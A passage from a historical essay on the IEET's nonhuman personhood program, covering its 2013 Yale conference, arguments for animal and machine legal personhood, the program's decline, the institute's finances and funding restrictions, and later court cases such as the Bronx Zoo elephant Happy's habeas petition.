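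Davis's position also has a difficulty, because she rejects ranking animals by intelligence yet spends several pages on research showing that birds reason, remember and plan. The research refutes the claim that chickens are stupid, but if intelligence shouldn't decide an animal's status, a stupid bird would deserve the same protection.

Saskia Stucki, a legal scholar from the University of Basel, suggested sentience as the criterion for personhood, since it implies vulnerability. Robert C. Jones of California State University also stressed the capacity for pain. In her abstract, which IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2013) reproduces, Stucki argues that legal personhood is separate from philosophical personhood and does not require reason or human birth. She would add the "animal person", whatever the animal's cognitive abilities, to the human beings and companies that the law already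 counts as persons.

Stucki's proposal would make both the pig and the parrot persons, without anyone having to test how well they think. She saw early signs of such a change in Swiss and German law, which no longer formally class animals as things. These signs are weaker than she suggests, since Swiss and German farmers still own pigs and send them to slaughter. Lovvorn's worry also applies fully to Stucki's proposal, because it would include chickens from the start.

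Andrew Fenton, another speaker from California State, drew on the ethics of research with children, in which a child who can't consent can still refuse. He argued that animals can express dissent too, and that experimenters should not destroy their ability to do so. Dissent is a better guide to an animal's wishes than the hypothetical consent Dvorsky relied on in 2006, because it is based on what the animal actually does.

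The closing talk, by the science-fiction writer David Brin, returned to uplift. Brin argued that humans, as the most successful intelligent species, owe other animals help to "crash through the evolutionary glass ceiling". He warned against assuming that animals in nature live an ideal existence, which Dvorsky says "ruffled the feathers" of many in the audience. The warning is reasonable, since wild animals go hungry and fall ill. That is a reason to relieve their hunger and illness, but not necessarily to uplift them, since a cleverer animal might suffer just as much.

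Davis called the idea "anthropomorphic arrogance" and noted that it conflicts with the right to bodily integrity that the NhRP was seeking. The conflict was awkward for the IEET, which had left uplift out of the program's mission statement but ended the program's main conference with it.

### Machines on the last day

Before the conference, Dvorsky had written that the program was also "looking ahead" to a time when AI and robots would need personhood so that they would not be abused, exploited or "left unaccountable". Neither he nor Wise gave accountability as a reason for animal personhood. Wise wanted chimpanzees to have rights without responsibilities, whereas Dvorsky thought a machine person would have to answer for what it did.

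The philosopher Samir Chopra made the main case for machine personhood. He had co-written a book on the legal status of artificial agents, meaning software that acts for people, such as by making contracts online. In his abstract, on an IEET page for *Personhood Beyond the Human*, he wrote that personhood for such agents is "not a conceptual impossibility" and that existing law might allow a dependent form of legal personality.

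Two days after the conference, Chopra (2013) explained the reasoning in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* by quoting from the book. He treats personhood as a status that a community grants when it finds the status useful. He says that definitions based on psychological traits count both too many and too few beings as persons, and that an agent's role in social and economic life matters more. If an agent forms contracts and people come to trust it, courts and legislatures may find it simplest to treat it as a person.

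They would then have to decide whether the agent could hold enough money to pay for the damage it caused, whether it would need insurance, and whether the new status would cost more than it saved. Chopra suggested that a legislature might create a "Turing register" of approved agents. He treated moral personhood as a separate question. He thought artificial agents were not close to having it and might need more sophisticated capacities first.

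Gruen's objection doesn't apply to Chopra, because he never claims to discover persons. His approach also explains how a machine could become a legal person without a human-like mind, just as companies did. It is less helpful to animals, because Tommy doesn't sign contracts and a wild whale has almost no dealings with human society. If the law can make a trading program a person for convenience, it can't reject a chimpanzee merely for being the wrong kind of thing. Animal personhood is therefore possible, but someone still has to give a reason for granting it.

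At Yale, Chopra said that regarding animals as "not-persons" lets us "continually mistreat and exploit them", and that artificial agents face the same danger. But only a being that can be wronged can be mistreated, and whether a chimpanzee or a program can be wronged depends on what it is like as well as on its relations with us. Davis worried in *Animal Personhood* that robots might gain personhood long before chickens. She may be right by Chopra's practical test, since businesses have a use for software that can make contracts and would lose money if chickens had rights.

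His general approach still has supporters. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also give up the search for a single definition and discuss assigning bundles of obligations to AI agents to keep them accountable.

Machines had only a small part in the event. The official agenda, as Chopra quotes it, mentions great apes, cetaceans and elephants but no machines, so Cook's advance description of enhancement fans "interested in the rights of robots and aliens" was misleading about the program of talks. Even Chopra's title mentioned lessons about animals' rights. The other known sessions on machines were held the same Sunday. According to the IEET, the philosopher Daryl Wennemann argued that robots and computers are persons only in theory, since we don't know whether such persons are possible. Bina48, a talking robot modeled on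 a living woman, took audience questions with its handler, according to another IEET page. Dvorsky's report has two short paragraphs on machine minds.

### After Yale

Dvorsky ended that report optimistically, writing that the movement had passed the first two phases of social reform and that people were no longer laughing at it or ignoring it. He wrote that it was now "truly in the midst of a fight" for legal personhood. Wise was a little more cautious and borrowed Churchill's phrase "the end of the beginning".

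Dvorsky was right that people had stopped ignoring the subject, since *The New York Times* had covered the conference and *Wired* had analyzed the lawsuits. But the fight he described was mainly the NhRP's, and he was too quick to say that the laughter had stopped. The College Fix's *Professors Push To Consider Animals Equal To Humans* said that Yale had hosted a debate on "whether humans are any better than animals".

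The institute posted the Yale talks online in December and January, and in June 2014 Dvorsky discussed animal and machine personhood on a radio show hosted by Richard Eskow. In September the institute's journal, JEET, published an issue on the subject, *NonHuman Personhood* (2014), with an introduction by Dvorsky and eight articles. Schwartz and Davis contributed versions of their Yale talks. In one article, Amy Michelle DeBaets asked whether a robot can pursue the good. In *Compassionate Coexistence*, Jürgens (2014) went much further than the program ever had and suggested that people can recognize personhood in trees and perhaps rocks.

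Dvorsky's introduction to *The Struggle for NonHuman Personhood* was gloomier than his remarks at Yale nine months earlier. Nearly four decades after Singer's *Animal Liberation*, he wrote, "very little has changed" in how people treat animals. The two views are compatible, because his remarks at Yale were about how much attention the cause received and his introduction was about what had happened to the animals.

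The issue's first article, *Evolving Notions of Nonhuman Personhood* (Riddle, 2014), deals with that difference. Dorothy Riddle, a consultant in British Columbia, asks whether recognizing an animal's moral standing is enough to change how people behave. An animal has moral standing if we ought to consider its welfare for its own sake. Riddle concludes that such recognition is "necessary but not sufficient". It is unclear whether her paper began at Yale. She uses the phrase "personhood beyond the human" once but doesn't mention the conference, and neither Dvorsky's report nor his list of announced speakers includes her.

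Riddle identifies six problems, beginning with which capacities matter and how to test for them fairly. Elephants, for example, showed self-recognition only after researchers gave them a mirror eight feet square. Other problems concern which rights animals should have and what to do when interests conflict. Her most original point is that humans decide who counts as a person and also have a stake in the answer. Every animal we recognize as a person limits what we may do, so we are tempted to recognize only the animals we already treat well.

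She is less careful with her terms. At first she equates personhood with moral standing, but later she grants crabs and lobsters limited moral standing without personhood. She also says that only a being with moral standing can be a legal person, but her next paragraph gives corporations as an example of legal persons, and they have no welfare of their own to consider.

Riddle's conclusion that recognition alone fails doesn't depend on these slips. As evidence, she cites an estimate that 29.8 million people were living in slavery in 2013, although almost everyone agrees that they are persons. Her conclusion matters for the program, which aimed to win recognition and had no plan for what would follow. Riddle wanted public education, then a period of voluntary change, then enforced laws.

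The figure shows that recognition is not enough, but it does not show that recognition achieves little. Riddle's own example of Matthew Hiasl Pan, a chimpanzee taken from Sierra Leone in 1982, suggests how much harm a lack of recognition can do. When his Austrian shelter faced bankruptcy in 2007, friends tried to set up a fund for his care. The courts held that he was an asset of the shelter, so he could not receive the money or have a guardian receive it for him.

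## How the program fell silent while the institute changed course

The last dated work closely tied to the program is the September 2014 issue of the institute's journal. Dvorsky clearly thought the work was unfinished. In the issue's *Introduction*, he complained that experimenters were using animals "at increasing rates" and that some scientists openly wanted to create genetically engineered monkeys with disorders such as schizophrenia.

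That December a New York appeals court ruled against Tommy, one of the chimpanzees in the NhRP's first suits, on the grounds that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. The judges did not challenge the scientific evidence, which included affidavits from nine primatologists. They answered the objection that babies can't bear duties either by saying that human beings can do so "collectively". Gizmodo's *Why An Appeals Court Was Wrong*, an io9 article from the day after the ruling, objected that this makes species the real test. It quotes David Cassuto, an animal law scholar at Pace University, who pointed out that a habeas corpus petition concerns an individual and not a species. The article doesn't mention the program, although it covered the program's own subject on the website where Dvorsky had done much of the program's public work.

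"Dormant" is a safer word for the program than "closed", because the institute does not seem to have announced its end. In May and August 2026 the IEET was still describing Dvorsky as the program's founder and chair, but this is weak evidence that the program was active, because the institute leaves old biographies online. IEET's *Senior Fellows* lists Russell Blackford as editor-in-chief of the institute's journal, under the journal's former title, although Mark Walker now edits it. The IEET's leadership page describes its managing director, Steven Umbrello, as still working on a PhD, although the institute was calling him Dr. Umbrello by 2023.

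The IEET's annual progress reports start with 2020, so they don't cover the years when the program went quiet. The institute describes the latest report, from December 2025, as a full account of its programs and plans, so that would be the natural place to look for any later news of this program.

The IEET's newsletters suggest that it is now focused on other issues. The May Day 2026 issue (IEET, 2026) covers basic income, job losses, data centers and the risk that AI could destroy humanity. It has nothing on animals, and the item closest to the program's subject is a link to a podcast on what machine consciousness would require. Post titles on the IEET's Substack from April to July 2025 include one about using genetics to bring back mammoths and dire wolves, but none about the legal status of living animals.

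### New staff and new subjects

Kris Notaro, one of the three people on the IEET's team at Yale, stepped down as managing director in May 2015. The IEET (2015) described his field as consciousness studies and the philosophy of mind, which are close to the program's subject. Umbrello, who took the post in April 2016, later did doctoral research on the ethics and design of AI. Dvorsky and Hughes both stayed, so the change of manager can't explain the program's silence by itself.

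The institute then moved toward university research. Its main American partner is the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, where Hughes is an associate provost. IEET's *Research built on real collaboration* dates their joint work to 2022, but the institute says elsewhere that the first fellowship began in 2021. The first fellow, Alec Stubbs, studied automation and the future of work. The next, Cody Turner, worked on AI and human cognition, including devices that connect brains to computers.

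The institute set up the Hub for Ethics and Emerging Technologies at the University of Turin, Italy, under Umbrello's direction. The hub works on human enhancement, trustworthy AI and the ethics of quantum technologies. Cristiano Calì is its enhancement fellow.

By June 2024 little remained of the four campaigns of 2006. IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) names artificial intelligence and human enhancement as the institute's two areas of work. In May 2026 IEET's *Research Programs* listed four programs and five fellows. The newest program concerns military AI and autonomous weapons, and none concerns animals or personhood.

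The institute's type of work had changed along with its subject. The 2011 program was a campaign to persuade the public that some animals are persons, whereas the fellowships produce journal articles, lectures and policy papers. If the institute had wanted to return to animal minds in the 2020s, it would probably have hired a postdoctoral fellow to study them rather than restart a campaign.

The institute never renounced the idea of nonhuman personhood. Its 2023 and 2024 reports repeat a sentence from the 2022 report in favor of extending personhood to all sentient beings, a wider group than the program ever named. But the sentence is part of a general statement of values, and the institute has attached no project to it.

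The same statement says "all sentient beings" should have protected rights to enhance themselves. The writer was probably thinking of humans and posthumans, but the literal wording also covers other sentient animals, such as hens. A right to enhancement for animals is close to what Dvorsky wanted for apes in 2006.

### Did the institute shrink?

The usual explanation for the program's silence is that the institute shrank. ProPublica's *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc* collects the IEET's American tax filings, which provide a partial test of that explanation.

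| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | $46,685 | $36,496 | $27,012 |
| 2012–2019 | gross receipts under $50,000 each year | not reported | not reported |
| 2020 | $100,117 | $713 | $101,244 |
| 2021 | $237,523 | $25,530 | $313,237 |
| 2022 | $423,317 | $154,894 | $524,114 |
| 2023 | $31,819 | $132,486 | $421,387 |
| 2024 | $614,974 | $186,476 | $1,053,759 |
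| 2025 | $103,496 | $198,352 | $899,978 |

From 2012 to 2019 the institute filed only a "postcard", a short form for charities with gross receipts below $50,000. The form doesn't include the amount, so these filings can't show whether the institute's receipts fell during those years.

They do show that the institute had little money when the program was most active. Revenue was below $50,000 in the launch year, and the institute filed only a postcard return for 2013, the year of the Yale conference. It still helped to organize that three-day conference, so a small income doesn't explain why the program stopped a year later.

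The years on either side of the gap provide better evidence of a decline. The institute held $27,012 at the end of 2011. It ended 2020 with $101,244 after a surplus of $99,404, which implies that it began that year with about $1,840. Its spending was $36,496 in 2011 and $713 in 2020. The pandemic may have made 2020 unusual, but the institute seems to have used up nearly all its reserves between the end of 2011 and the start of 2020.

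So there is some truth to the claim that it shrank, at least financially, but the date is missing. If the money ran out in 2014 or 2015, that would fit the program's silence well, whereas a collapse in 2018 would have come too late to cause the silence.

A lack of money doesn't explain why the program didn't return after 2020. By 2025 the institute was richer than it had ever been while the program was active. It spent more than five times as much that year as in 2011, and its net assets were more than thirty times as large. Net assets don't follow each year's surplus or deficit exactly, probably because the value of the institute's investments changes.

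Dvorsky also stayed. The 2020 filing lists him as chair, and the 2025 filing lists him as a board member. ProPublica shows no pay for him or Hughes in any year from 2020 on, while Umbrello received $12,572 in 2021 and more in each of the next three years. The available figures don't show whether the program had a paid director in its active years.

### Counting the names

The number of fellows and affiliates is a second measure of the institute. The IEET started its affiliate scholars scheme with six members in July 2010. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies* lists 26 fellows and 25 affiliate scholars. It cites a staff page accessed in January 2015, but an editor could have changed the numbers without changing the citation. In 2026 the institute's website listed 27 fellows, two of them senior, and IEET's *Affiliates* listed 11 names.

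The number of fellows has therefore hardly changed, and the number of affiliates has fallen by more than half. But the institute was still recruiting affiliates when the program went quiet. In *New Affiliate Scholars*, Messerly (2014) announced two appointments that November, including his own. The IEET announced four more the following September, and in the same month it appointed Notaro and the scholar Roland Benedikter. It had also set up an advisory board in May 2015, and the board had 18 members by the end of September.

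The institute also led or co-sponsored five conferences in 2014, including one on the future of love and sex and another on existential risk. Given this activity, it does not appear to have been closing programs because it could no longer run them.

These counts measure reputation better than work, because the positions are honorary and a fellow who does nothing for ten years can stay on the list. The institute's numbers are also inconsistent, since its 2024 report refers to "our fifteen fellows". The list does show that the institute has kept its ties to people with relevant interests. David Brin, who gave the closing talk at Yale, is still a fellow. So are Linda MacDonald Glenn, a lawyer and bioethicist whose research includes "evolving notions of personhood", and Wendell Wallach, who belongs to a research group on animal ethics at Yale.

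### The Otten bequest

Much of the money IEET received after 2020 was a bequest from Klaus Otten, paid through the Otten Trust. It can fund only programs on the ethical and policy implications of artificial intelligence and human enhancement. IEET's *2023 Progress Report & 2024 Plans* (2023) reported that the institute had received about $434,000 of an expected total of about $1.1 million. Six months later, the institute said it had received more than half of an expected $1 million.

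These figures don't match the tax filings, which show about $716,000 in contributions from 2020 to 2023. The difference may have come from other large donors, or the report's figure may have been out of date.

There was very little other money by then. The 2023 report lists $800 in small donations over two years. According to the filing for 2023, the institute received $16 in contributions that year and relied on its investments and savings. Since that year it has filed the return for private foundations, a category that American tax law generally applies to charities without broad public support.

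The bequest probably left animal personhood unfunded. The institute could not properly have spent Otten's money on a campaign for elephants, and it had almost no unrestricted income. No one at the institute is known to have given this as the reason for the program's silence. The bequest can't have caused that silence, which had already lasted more than five years when the first payment arrived, but it could at most explain why the new money did not bring the program back.

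The restriction doesn't explain the neglect of machines. Whether an AI system could be a person, and how the law should respond, is clearly a question about the ethical and policy implications of AI. Hughes and Dvorsky had both written in favor of personhood for machines, and the bequest could have paid for a fellow to work on that subject. Instead, the institute's American fellowships went to the future of work, human cognition and war.

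One possible reason is that its partners thought the question premature. Nir Eisikovits, Hughes's most frequent collaborator at UMass Boston, wrote an article for *The Conversation* titled "AI isn't close to becoming sentient". Someone who believes that will find automation and autonomous weapons more urgent, since they already affect people. Another reason may be that the program left little to revive, since it had dealt so little with machines. Both reasons are guesses, and the institute's choice may simply have followed the interests of the people it hired.

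The IEET's closest current work to the program is a 12-month project with the Pontifical University Antonianum in Rome on whether a computer could in principle reproduce human experience or whether there are limits no technology can overcome. The project's description on the IEET's partnerships page refers to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as "advanced forms of cognitive simulation". That wording already leans toward the view that such systems don't have experiences of their own.

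The project still matters to machine personhood. If experience can't be computed, a conventional computer program can't be sentient, and a definition of personhood that covers all sentient beings would exclude it. If it can be, someone would still have to decide which systems have experience and what rights should follow, but the project's description doesn't mention rights.

### The same questions elsewhere

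Other organizations kept working on the questions the program had raised. The NhRP, always a separate organization, continued to file lawsuits. Its best-known case concerned Happy, the Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo that had passed the mirror test by touching a mark on her own head while looking at her reflection.

The NhRP sought a writ of habeas corpus for her in 2018 to have her moved to a sanctuary. In June 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against her five to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It also worried about how a different ruling would affect property rights, farming and medical research. The decision largely confirmed Jonathan Lovvorn's 2013 warning that judges would be afraid of where animal personhood might lead.

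The two dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, noted that courts had used habeas corpus to free people whom the law did not treat as full persons, including slaves. This counters the claim that only those who already have full legal rights can benefit from the writ. It doesn't settle whether the writ should extend to another species, because the people freed were all human.

The ruling was a defeat for the program on one of its four named groups of animals. It also raises doubt about the program's plan to supply allies with scientific evidence. In both Tommy's case and Happy's, the judges were willing to grant a good deal about the animal's mind but still refused the writ. More research on elephant cognition would not have answered their objection, which was about whom the law is for.

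The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy (CMEP) at New York University studies the consciousness, moral status and legal status of nonhumans, "biological as well as artificial". The philosopher Jeff Sebo directs CMEP, which began as a program in fall 2022 and became an endowed center in fall 2024. Its mission is to find out which nonhumans, including both animals and AI systems, have minds that matter and what people owe them. The IEET, by contrast, began in 2011 with a list of species it had already judged to be persons.
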